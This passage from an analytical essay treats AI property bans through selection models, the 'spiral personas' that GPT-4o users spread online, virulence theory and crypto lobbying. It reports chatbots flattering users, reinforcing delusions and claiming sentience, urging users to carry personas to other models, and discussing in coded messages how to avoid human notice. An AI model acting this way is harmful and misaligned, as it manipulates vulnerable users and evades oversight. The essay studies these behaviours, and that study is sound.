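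The opening model gives a rough idea of how each substitute would affect selection. The agent with separate routes has earning skill 12, recruiting skill 4 and no support from its deployer, so a complete ban cuts its resources from 16 units to 4. Suppose that tradable credits let it keep half its earnings, that its deployer gives it 6 units of credits it can't trade, or that clients pay it in kind, but only as far as they believe in it, so that it keeps a share h/10 of its earnings.

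| After a complete ban | Resources | Selection on recruiting | Selection on earning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tradable credits | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Non-transferable credits from the deployer | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reputation | 8.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Tradable credits restore much of the advantage of wealth and weaken selection on recruiting, though that selection stays above its pre-ban level of 0.06. Reputation more than doubles an agent's resources but leaves selection on recruiting as strong as under a ban with no substitute. An agent with recruiting skill 1 would have 7 units with tradable credits and 2.2 with reputation. If it needs 5 units a round to run, it survives with credits but not with reputation.

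Borrowed accounts would work much like reputation, because a person has to agree to lend one, and someone who lends one to an AI system is close to being a nominee. Agents must be believed to exchange favours with each other, so this rewards similar skills. Trading data depends much less on charm and gives an advantage to agents whose owners have given them access to something valuable, such as a company's sales records.

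Reputation would favour persuasion less if it tracked the quality of an agent's work. If independent checks fixed the share of earnings at 40 per cent regardless of clients' opinions, the agent would still have 8.8 units, but selection on recruiting would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. The third registry in ERC-8004 is meant for such checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

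## Spiral personas: chatbot characters that people spread for free

Credits, favours and reputations only help an AI system that has something to trade, but some people have spread chatbot characters online without being paid. A persona is a stable character that a chatbot adopts and that a user can carry to another chat or model. Adele Lopez, a software engineer and independent AI safety researcher, described one family of them in September 2025 in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. She named them spiral personas because the chatbots kept writing about spirals as a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth.

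### From awakening to project

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and only a few until early April. Then many users of GPT-4o, at the time OpenAI's most widely used model, began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. People often blame a late-April update that made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, but Lopez points out that the rise began weeks before it. Users also credited a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on past chats, but that also came slightly too late.

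Lopez tells the rest month by month, though she warns that the timing varied a lot and that she chose the order partly for the sake of the story. In May, a typical user joined or returned to Reddit and introduced the persona to forums about AI sentience with a long declaration written by the chatbot. The user's earlier interests disappeared from the account. Users called themselves and their personas "dyads", and many of these relationships became romantic. In June, the user took up a project for the persona. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing but chatbot text, and users were copying messages back and forth so that two chatbots could converse. One such conversation switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read at sight, so the users probably no longer knew what they were passing on. She decoded it and found rules against violence and a publicity plan that called for three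 posts a day on X and a first task for each recruit.

Some users wrote and shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Others saved a "spore", a description of their chatbot's persona, so that they could restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Users also founded forums and websites and published manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting this material into the training data of future models.

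Some campaigned for AI rights. *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), an update Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI, reprints one list of demands. The list has ten rights, including existence, memory, refusal and sanctuary, but not the right to own money or property.

### 115 cases

Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand because she didn't want to rely on AI tools that might distort the findings. In the comments under her essay, she says she had recorded 115 cases and guesses that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Verge, she later put the total at about 10,000 at one point in 2025. She gives ChatGPT 190 million daily users, so 10,000 cases would be about one per 19,000 users.

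Even this fraction is uncertain, because Lopez could only find people who posted. One commenter noted that most people write little or nothing online, and that if this is also true of people with spiral personas, more than a million could have had one. Lopez's figure would then be far too low, but nearly all those users would have kept the persona to themselves, so the personas would also be much worse at getting people to spread them than her cases suggest. About 30 per cent of the accounts seemed to be new, which suggests that some people joined Reddit to post about their persona.

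Lopez's figure for projects has the same problem. In 2025 she called projects a very consistent development, but by March 2026 she put them at about 30 per cent of cases. That is still a lot for something that takes so much effort, though the cases are all people who were already posting in public for their persona.

She also lists factors that seemed to predict who was affected, including heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. She had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much more common these were among her cases than among other people who post at length about AI on Reddit.

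### Parasites or a good cause

The word "parasitic" in Lopez's title refers to harm to the user combined with behaviour that spreads the persona. She thought that psychosis was the exception, that many cases were benign, and that effects on users ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. But most cases seemed parasitic to her, mainly because the chatbots reinforced users' false beliefs. When a commenter challenged this, she said she had tried to write that most instances were not harmful but couldn't honestly do so.

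She based this judgement on posts and did not interview or examine the people who wrote them. One man wrote in the comments that from April to late June he hardly slept or ate, felt invincible, and believed the chatbot was connected directly to his brain. Another commenter told him this was textbook mania, and he partly agreed.

The commenter who challenged Lopez thought "misguided altruism" a better description than parasitism, because people who believe that a sentient being is in trouble would naturally post strange texts on its behalf. The commenter compared the essay to an account of Christianity that described the Bible as a text copying itself through human hosts, without mentioning that Christians believe what it says. Lopez answered that the host's consent doesn't matter, because a parasite could make an infected ant feel happy and eager to share the feeling. She also thinks that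 many users acted out of an inflated sense of their own importance that the chatbot had encouraged.

Lopez is right that once someone has copied a persona, their motive doesn't matter for selection. But her critic adds that nobody can predict which personas will spread without knowing why people spread them. Motives also matter for policy, because a person who posts out of compassion won't stop when a law bars the chatbot from holding a bank account, and might well see the law as one more injustice.

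### Where the pattern comes from

Training is the most obvious alternative explanation to the idea that the personas are agents with their own aims. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, which can make them sycophantic, meaning they agree with and flatter users. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants held conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In some conversations GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and encouraged delusions, while GPT-5 more often calmed the conversation and described itself as a machine. However, one research assistant noted that GPT-5 kept entertaining ideas when it could have ended the discussion.

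*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on real conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people, 391,562 messages in all, and used a language model to label them. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. The model's labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own (a kappa of 0.57), about as well as the researchers agreed with one another (0.61). All 19 people or their families had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so these percentages don't show how common such messages are among ordinary users.

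Claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations, but Moore and colleagues can't tell whether the claims kept people talking or long conversations produced the claims. If the claims kept people talking, they gave the chatbot more running time, which is part of fitness as the opening model defines it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which flattery misleads even a perfectly rational user. Suppose, for example, that a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a chatbot is conscious, and expects it to claim consciousness 80 per cent of the time if it is conscious and 20 per cent if it isn't. If the user treats each claim as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 31 per cent after one claim, 64 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. But a chatbot trained to please might make the claim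 to anyone who seemed to hope for it, in which case the three claims provide no evidence that it is conscious.

The user's own interests are another possible source. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Spiralism* that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre sees the ELIZA effect at work. In this effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, people credit a program with understanding when it is only returning what they put in. Lopez found some support for this, since the few personas that opposed spiralism seemed to mirror their users' opinions. But people with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes, and some were upset that others had apparently stolen their insights. Users' interests could explain why someone asked a chatbot about its soul, but not why so many chatbots replied with spirals.

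*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) links the imagery to the structure of the conversations, in which each reply feeds the next, so recursion and mirrors are apt metaphors. There is also evidence that models can produce the pattern without having read about it. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data end in August 2024. Themes of resonance and persistence also appear in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI agents, but the prompts that started each outbreak already contained those themes.

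Role play fits many of the same facts. A chatbot continues the kind of text it has been given, so a user who treats it as an awakening mind gets replies in that character. One user spent six months believing that several chatbots might be conscious, then asked them directly. They replied that they had been performing because he seemed to value it. Lopez doubts that this was a true account of their motives, since a sycophantic chatbot would also confess to a user who had begun to expect it. Role play and sycophancy are compatible, and together they probably explain most of what the chatbots wrote, but they explain less well why people spent months publishing it.

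### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it permanently on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*). Some of the users who campaigned to keep it had spiral personas.

In March 2026 Lopez wrote that about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about spirals since the August removal. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech summary of The Verge's report, dates the drop to the February retirement instead. Lopez's date is safer to rely on, but it makes the drop harder to interpret, because GPT-4o was available again soon after that. People also lose interest in most online crazes within a few months, and Lopez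 didn't track any other group of accounts for comparison.

The half that carried on are at least as informative. Users had already moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. Lopez says they often did so at the chatbot's suggestion. So a company can retire a model without ending the characters that people first met on it. It also can't withdraw copies of open models like Gemma that people have already downloaded.

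### How much of this was spreading?

Independent appearances of a persona in separate chats don't count as spread. Lopez writes in her update that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed prompt. In the few transcripts she had found by 2025, the user had often started with a seed prompt, but those transcripts may not be typical.

Suppose that a new personas appear by themselves each month, that each lasts a month, and that each leads to an average of R others through its user's posts. If R is below 1, the number of cases settles at

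cases = a/(1 − R).

With a = 100 and R = 0.2, posts produce 25 of the 125 cases. With R = 0.9, they produce 900 of 1,000. Selection for recruiting skill can have a strong effect when R is 0.9, but little when it is 0.2. Nobody has measured R, but SMARTmania reports that many accounts got practically no response, which suggests that it is low.

Seeds may also pass on little information. One commenter compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. If a seed only triggers something that every model can already do, one seed's offspring will look much like another's, and small improvements in a seed won't accumulate.

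Spores are better candidates for inheritance because they record a particular character in detail. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into many conversations, revising it along the way. Keeping the versions that work is selection, but here one user did the selecting and every copy went back to that user.

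Personas might also spread through training data. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes how academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and published two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots then told people it was real. Users' manifestos might influence later models in the same way, but Lopez's test with Gemma shows that a model can write about spirals without them.

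### Recruiting without money

No spiral persona owned anything. Each one ran on a user's account, and the user or the AI company paid for the computing. In the opening model's formula for separate routes, earning skill m is 0, which leaves

W = s + h.

The ban, e, makes no difference here. These personas owned no assets, so a law like Ohio's House Bill 469 would have taken nothing from them and would not have required a human to hold anything for them. It also wouldn't have changed the return to winning people over.

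The personas do support the model's assumption that people will give an AI system resources without being paid by it. Truth Terminal's admirers could hope to make money from its coins, but Lopez's users gave up their evenings and old hobbies, and some ran forums, for a character that had no coin. They mostly supplied attention and more chats. None of the accounts describes a persona getting its own server this way, so on this evidence, recruiting people brings a persona copies much more readily than savings.

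The spread of spiral personas is not evidence that barring AI from owning assets would make AI systems recruit more, because no ban was in force and the personas displaced ordinary chatbot conversations, not agents with money. A ban could still help the personas indirectly, because an agent that both earns and recruits would lose its earnings, and with them any advantage over a persona that only recruits. Testing this would require observing agents that can earn and personas that can only recruit as they compete for the same users, with and without a ban.

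Lopez thinks that if the personas really are agents pursuing their own aims, people could trade with them instead of being used by them. She guesses that the personas would at least want credits for running their own models. A ban on AI ownership would complicate this trade, because an AI system would need someone else to hold its credits, and the obvious candidate would be the user it had already won over.

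## Virulence theory: how dependence on a host changes the harm a parasite does

Lopez called spiral personas parasitic because most of them seemed to harm the people who spread them. Virulence theory is about how much harm a parasite evolves to do. Biologists call this harm virulence and usually measure it as the extra mortality the parasite causes among its hosts. The theory is relevant here because barring AI from owning assets would make AI systems depend more on people, and a parasite's dependence on its host affects how harmful it becomes.

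A parasite has to multiply inside its host to infect others, and this multiplying harms the host. A milder strain can lose out to a harsher one if it infects fewer hosts. An older view was that successful parasites become harmless, since a parasite that kills its host usually dies too. Anderson and May (1982), in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*, complained that most medical and ecological textbooks repeated this claim without support.

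### The trade-off between harm and spread

The usual measure of a parasite's spread is R0, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when nobody else has the disease yet. It is the rate at which the host infects others multiplied by the average length of an infection:

R0 = β(α)/(d + α).

Here α is the added mortality and β is the transmission rate, which rises with α. The rate at which infections end anyway, through recovery or an unrelated death, is d. With d = 0.02 per week, an infection that did no harm would last 50 weeks on average. An added mortality of 0.02 per week cuts that to 25 weeks.

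Suppose that β = c√α, where c is a constant, so that a strain has to do four times the harm to spread twice as fast. The slope of R0 is zero where

(d + α)/(2√α) = √α, which gives α = d.

The most successful strain therefore adds as much mortality as there would be endings without it. If d = 0.02 per week, the best α is 0.02. If d = 0.2, so that a harmless infection would last only five weeks, the best α is 0.2, ten times higher. With c = 1, R0 comes out as follows:

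| Added mortality per week | R0 if d = 0.02 | R0 if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The harsher strain loses more future transmission than it gains when infections last long. If infections end soon anyway, it has little future transmission to lose, and the milder strain dies out because each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case.

In both cases half of the infected hosts die of the parasite, because α is half of d + α, but they die ten times faster in the second. In *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of the field, Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) warn that the share of infected hosts that die can even move in the opposite direction from the death rate the theory describes.

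The result also depends on the square root. If β = cα^k, the best α for the parasite is kd/(1 − k), so k = 0.8 gives 4d. With k = 1, spread rises in proportion to harm, and more harm is always better for the parasite. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (2021) lists studies that support a curve that levels off, but *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* (2017) notes that few studies have tested this assumption. Cressler and colleagues say that direct demonstrations of the trade-off itself are surprisingly uncommon, partly because experimenters seldom measure the quantities in the formula.

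R0 is also the wrong measure of a strain's success while a disease is still spreading fast. The strain whose cases grow fastest takes over, and its growth rate is c√α − d − α. This rate is highest at α = c²/4, or 0.25 when c = 1, whatever d is. Cressler and colleagues report a consensus among theorists that virulence is higher early in an epidemic and falls as uninfected hosts become scarce.

### Rabbits in Australia

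Scientists released myxoma virus into Australia's wild rabbits in 1950 to reduce their numbers. The original strain killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (2012), slightly weaker strains dominated, though they still killed 90 to 99 per cent. These strains had an advantage because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on the rabbit's skin, and a rabbit that lives longer is bitten more often.

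Researchers sorted samples of myxoma virus into five grades by testing them on laboratory rabbits (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*).

| Grade | Share of rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

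Grade 3 dominated for the next 30 years. In the laboratory, mosquitoes transmitted grade 4 best and grade 5 poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems controlled grade 5 too soon. An intermediate level of harm did best, as the trade-off predicts. Something similar happened in Europe after a French landowner infected two wild rabbits with a different strain in 1952. By 1962, grade 3 made up 64 per cent of 222 British samples.

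The myxoma case is better evidence that parasites evolve towards an optimal level of harm than that they become gentle. The successful strains still killed most unprotected rabbits, and the rabbits were evolving as well. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, the share that died from one standard strain fell from 90 to 26 per cent over seven yearly epidemics. Kerr and colleagues think this resistance is the most likely reason that grade 3 strains outcompeted the milder grade 4 strains in the wild. The virus then became more dangerous again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022) reports that some samples from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had.

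### Descendants, and survival outside the host

A parasite can also pass from a host to its offspring. It then depends on the host reproducing as well as surviving, so the theory predicts less harm. Cressler and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Bull, Molineux and Rice on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Passing to the host's descendants favoured milder strains, while infecting new hosts favoured harsher ones.

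Suppose bacteria carrying a mild phage double once an hour, and a harsher phage slows its hosts to 0.9 doublings an hour. If both phages start with the same number of hosts and neither can infect new bacteria, the mild phage will have four times as many hosts as the harsher one after 20 hours, or 80 per cent of the total.

This prediction has strong support from experiments, including a later one with two strains of the phage lambda. The strain that spread mostly by infection dominated early, and the one that passed mostly to its hosts' descendants took over as uninfected bacteria ran out, much as a mathematical model had predicted. But experimenters can make a parasite spread only from hosts to their descendants, which few parasites do in nature because a lineage that never infects new hosts is likely to die out.

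By contrast, a parasite that can survive for a long time without a host loses less when its host dies, because material left behind can infect somebody later. Walther and Ewald (2004) compared 16 microbes that infect the human respiratory tract and found that the ones that survived longer outside the body killed a larger share of the people they infected. The smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium survive much longer outside the body than rhinoviruses, which cause colds.

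Sixteen species are a small sample, and a correlation across such different organisms could have other causes. Cressler and colleagues describe a comparison of 16 phages with the opposite result, in which the more virulent ones broke down faster in the environment. In another experiment, a virus that evolved to last longer outside cells did less damage to them. In early mathematical models, durability favoured harm only while the number of infections was changing, though later models extended the result to more situations, including parasites that spread both directly and through the environment. By 2015, Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that directly changed transmission through the environment.

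### Vaccinated chickens

Some vaccines prevent illness without preventing infection. Biologists call them leaky. Let x be the mortality that a strain adds in an unvaccinated host, and suppose that a vaccine prevents a share v of those deaths but leaves transmission unchanged. Then

R0 = c√x/(d + (1 − v)x), which peaks at x = d/(1 − v).

With d = 0.02 and a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of deaths, the best x for the parasite rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Once the parasite has adapted, it kills vaccinated hosts as fast as it killed hosts before the vaccine, and it kills unvaccinated hosts ten times as fast.

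Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, tested part of this with Marek's disease, a virus that chickens catch by inhaling contaminated dust. The two deadliest of their five strains killed every unvaccinated bird within 10 days, before it had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds with the same strains mostly survived and shed far more virus in total, although less on any given day. In a second experiment, the researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died without infecting any of their companions, whereas vaccinated birds infected all of theirs, and those companions died.

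The experiments show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation, but Read and colleagues say their data don't show that it produced them. Poultry farming changed over the same period, and the lifespan of chickens raised for meat halved, which raises d in the formula and would favour harsher strains by itself. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* (2016) points out that the disease was already worsening in the 1960s, before farmers had a vaccine. Vaccination may also benefit unvaccinated birds, because vaccinated ones can pass on a smaller dose. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* (2020) examines this effect.

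Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, doubt that imperfect vaccines commonly have this effect. People have used some vaccines for almost a century without a major rise in the virulence of the diseases concerned, although whooping cough may be a partial exception. They distinguish two ways a virus can adapt to a treatment that slows its growth. It can grow faster to compensate, which makes it more dangerous to untreated hosts, or it can change so that the treatment no longer works, which need not make it more dangerous. The original theory left out the second possibility.

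### What this implies for a ban on AI property

If we apply the formula to AI, the host is a person whose money, accounts or effort an AI system uses. β is the rate at which the relationship brings the system further users or copies. d is the rate at which such relationships end for reasons other than harm, such as people losing interest or a company retiring the model. α is the additional rate at which they end because the system does harm, for instance when a user runs out of money or falls ill. Nobody has measured any of these rates, or shown that an AI system gains anything by treating users more harshly.

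An AI system that owns assets resembles a parasite that can survive without a host, since it can pay for its server while it looks for another user. We can compare a mild system (α = 0.02) with a harsh one (α = 0.2), assuming that each has enough money of its own to pay for 16 copies in the time a relationship with a user would produce the number of copies in the R0 table.

| | Relationships that would last 50 weeks | Relationships that would last 5 weeks |
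|---|---|---|
| With its own money | Mild system makes 8% more copies | Harsh system makes 3% more |
| After a complete ban | Mild system makes 74% more | Harsh system makes 74% more |

An AI system's success depends less on how it treats people when it has its own money. Barring AI from owning assets would therefore greatly increase the advantage of milder systems where relationships last, and increase the advantage of harsher systems by as much where relationships are brief.

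By this reasoning, it matters whom a ban makes an AI agent depend on. Ohio's House Bill 469 would assign an agent's assets to the person who built or runs it. That person will often stay for years, so the agent would be under pressure to treat them well. The pressure would be the opposite if the agent had to find one stranger after another to lend it an account. Changing auditors every few months makes it harder for an AI company manager to build up goodwill, but it would also shorten each relationship, so the manager would lose less by mistreating an auditor.

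But "mild" has a narrow meaning in this argument, because harm counts against a system only if it ends the relationship. A chatbot that cut a user off from friends and family might keep that user longer, and it would count as harmless under the formula. The risk of being found out may limit a system's harm as much as the risk of exhausting its user. *Death is overrated* (2023) considers whether detection of an infection, as well as the host's death, limits virulence. Similarly, a user's relatives might end a relationship that the user would have continued.

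Spiral personas suggest that dependence on people doesn't always make a parasite less harmful. They owned nothing and depended completely on people, often for months, yet Lopez judged most cases harmful. That might fit the early stage of an epidemic, when the theory predicts that selection favours rapid spread over long relationships with hosts. It might equally mean that the chatbots' behaviour came from training and had little to do with what helped a persona spread.

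A ban on AI ownership could act like a leaky vaccine if it protected people from the harm of dealing with an AI system but let the system keep getting resources through them. Suppose a law bars AI ownership, lets people hold money for AI, and reimburses 90 per cent of what they lose. Holders would then stay with systems they would otherwise have left. If the system's own losses from exploiting holders also fall by 90 per cent, the level of exploitation that is most successful for it rises tenfold, and anyone without the protection bears the full harm. A ban without this protection is not leaky in this sense, even if some agents evade it.

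Bull and Antia's distinction applies here too. An agent that adapts to a ban by hiding its wallet has no new reason to treat people differently, but one that adapts by recruiting more aggressively may do them more harm. Which response is more common would depend on whether it is easier to hide assets or persuade people.

### Persona Parasitology

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies these ideas to spiral personas and draws predictions from them. Douglas argues that the thing that copies itself is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it.

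A persona's apparent character is therefore a poor guide to the pattern's effects. A character could sincerely want peaceful coexistence while the pattern that produces it spreads at users' expense. Selection could favour personas that seem to suffer, or do suffer, if distress moves people to help. Douglas does not think this justifies ignoring what personas say, but he would judge a pattern by what happens to the people who carry it.

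He identifies four routes by which a pattern can spread, each with a different tolerance for harm.

| Route | Biological counterpart | Expected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Direct contact | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| Users who post and recruit | A carrier, such as a mosquito | Higher, because the user only has to function long enough to post |
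| Text that enters training data | Survival outside the host | Potentially the highest, because the user only has to upload the text |
| Messages between AI systems | Direct contact among AIs | Unclear, because nothing selects against harming people |

A pattern cannot be equally good at every route, so Douglas expects strains to specialise. Some of the biology behind the table is uncertain. Cressler and colleagues found that mathematical models do not support a general rule that parasites spread by carriers such as mosquitoes evolve to do more harm, and that the evidence is mixed. Douglas also sees a complication in the human case, because a visibly unwell user may be a poor advocate, but a breakdown attracts attention.

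His most testable prediction was that distinct strains would appear within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships and others would burn out fast, and they would differ in the platforms they used and the people they attracted. He wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026. Personas that each used several routes at once would count against the parasite comparison.

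Nobody appears to have published a survey that sorts personas into strains, so the test has no clear result. The available evidence does not favour the prediction. Lopez reported in 2025 that users often combined several of these routes for one persona, which Douglas said would count against him. When she revisited her original cases in December 2025, only about half were still active, and later reports describe the decline of one movement more than its division into several. But quiet relationships would leave few public traces, so a mild strain could exist unnoticed.

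There may also have been too little time for a variant to spread. Suppose one starts at 1 per cent of cases and spreads 10 per cent better in each generation. If a generation takes a week, the variant reaches about 54 per cent after 50 generations, or roughly a year. If copying depends on new models that companies train every three months, it reaches only 1.5 per cent in the same time. Douglas allowed for slow change if the phenomenon stayed small, but he accepted that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting it.

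He made three other predictions:

- Traits that help a persona move between models, such as seeking continuity and arguing for AI rights, should persist, while decoration such as spirals should drift.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- Harm should split between quiet, mild cases and dramatic ones, with fewer in between.

He was least sure of the last. He wrote his essay after Lopez had reported chatbots writing in codes and discussing how to avoid human notice, so those reports cannot confirm the second.

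### Where the comparison breaks down

People design AI systems, and the systems can reason about what works, whereas a virus does not plan its mutations. A developer can make a companion chatbot more demanding because a test showed that this earned more, or less demanding because the first version upset people, without waiting for one variant to outcompete the other. An AI agent could adjust its own messages in the same way. Douglas expects such design to speed up adaptation. He hopes that more capable models will be better at refusing to take part, but suspects this will happen more slowly than the patterns evolve.

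Design also weakens the trade-off between spread and harm. The formula assumes that a strain cannot spread faster without doing more harm, because a virus has to multiply in the host's tissues. A chatbot has no equivalent constraint. A developer might find a way to make it both more popular and better for its users, or a scammer might find a way to make it more harmful without making it spread faster.

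Users can also freely mix text from different personas. They can paste the opening of one seed into another persona's description and add a manifesto from a third, and a language model can blend them in seconds. Biological strains exchange genes too, but within limits that keep lineages recognisable. Free mixing could let a persona combine the loyalty built by a long relationship with the reach of public posting, which would undermine the prediction that strains specialise. Douglas doubts that personas will mix this much, because a strong sense of identity seems to help a persona spread, and too much mixing would destroy that identity.

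Finally, people in the position of hosts can change the rules, whereas rabbits became resistant only because the susceptible ones died. OpenAI chose to end access to GPT-4o, and companies can filter spiral material out of training data or change how a chatbot's memory works. Douglas prefers measures like these to training models to firmly deny having a persona, which he thinks would mostly fail and might backfire. Legislators can also change how long the relationships last. If a law required the same person to answer for an AI agent for several years, d would fall, and an agent that drove its holder away early would lose more.

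## People who gain from an AI and campaign for its rights

Legislators could repeal a ban on AI property. AI systems can't vote, but people who make money from them or are fond of them can, and either group might press for repeal.

### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often gets its way against a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. A change in the law benefits everyone in a group, even those who did nothing to bring it about, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. This problem is worst in large groups, where one person's effort makes almost no difference and nobody notices who didn't help.

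Suppose lifting a ban would bring 10,000 people $5,000 a year each and cost 100 million people 50 cents a year each, perhaps because AI agents with their own assets would leave more damage uncompensated. The total gains and losses would both be $50 million a year. But someone with $5,000 at stake has a reason to read the bill and call a legislator, while for someone who stands to lose 50 cents, finding out about the bill would take time worth more than that.

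Even the people who gain would struggle to raise money. If every $100,000 of campaigning raised the chance of repeal by one percentage point, a $100 donation would raise it by a thousandth of a point, which is worth 5 cents to the donor in the first year. But for the 10,000 gainers together, spending $100,000 would bring an expected $500,000 a year. Olson explains that some groups get past this problem by offering benefits only to paying members, while others have a member with so much at stake that it pays to act alone. Here, that member would need to gain about $10 million a year. How unequally people share an AI system's wealth may therefore matter more than how many people share it.

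### What the crypto industry's money bought

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, is the clearest recent example of asset holders in politics. A super PAC is an American committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The funding looks like Olson's case of a few members with very large stakes. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found that eight committees raised $216.1 million of the $274 million that all crypto and AI committees took in between January 2025 and June 2026, and that a handful of connected donors supplied most of the money.

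In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. He lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. When Brown ran again, Ackley (2026) reported, his campaign spoke carefully about crypto and promised that he would keep an open mind. The industry's money may also have influenced other politicians before it was spent. Fairshake's network of committees had $193 million at the start of 2026 (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and the crypto critic White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the committees' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them.

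The industry then spent $64 million on the Ohio race, more than the 10,000 gainers in the example would together receive in a year, and Brown won. A spokesman claimed that Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White counts 74 wins in the 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, but only 10 in 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losers. The industry had already failed in September, when the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, a bill to set rules for digital assets (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*).

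Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, so the national mood may explain both results better than crypto money. The industry did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive contests backed winners. But Fortune (2026) reports that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, which she won.

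Few voters would follow a state bill about AI property, so it would probably be closer to a primary than to the Ohio Senate race. Olson's small group should have its largest advantage in contests like that.

### Who would want a ban lifted

People who own crypto campaign over rules about assets they already have, but people who make money from an AI system may not want the system to own anything.

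Holders of coins tied to an AI have the clearest motive. Buyers of GOAT valued it partly because they believed that an AI was really behind Truth Terminal, so a law that let the bot own its wallet might support the price. But they could profit without such a law. Andy Ayrey, the bot's maker, told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from what was basically "a baby". The published accounts of Truth Terminal describe its holders promoting coins, not lobbying, though reporters interested in the bot's jokes could easily have missed any lobbying.

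The staff of a foundation that holds an AI system's money have mixed interests. Truth Terminal's foundation exists because the bot can't own property or sign contracts, so its staff could lose their jobs if the law changed.

Investors in AI-run companies have even less to gain, because the company already owns its assets and an AI system that kept the profits would be taking them from the shareholders. Investors do need the law to let software manage the company, as Argentina's bill would, but that bill came from the government rather than from investors.

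The same reasoning applies to the firms that develop AI. White puts the two industries' election spending at $250 million and crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI committees. AI firms keep what their systems earn, and would have to give some of it up if the systems could own property. They might still want an AI legal person to take the blame when something goes wrong, as Brakel fears. Companies that lobby over AI personhood are therefore more likely to ask for protection from lawsuits than for AI bank accounts.

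### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

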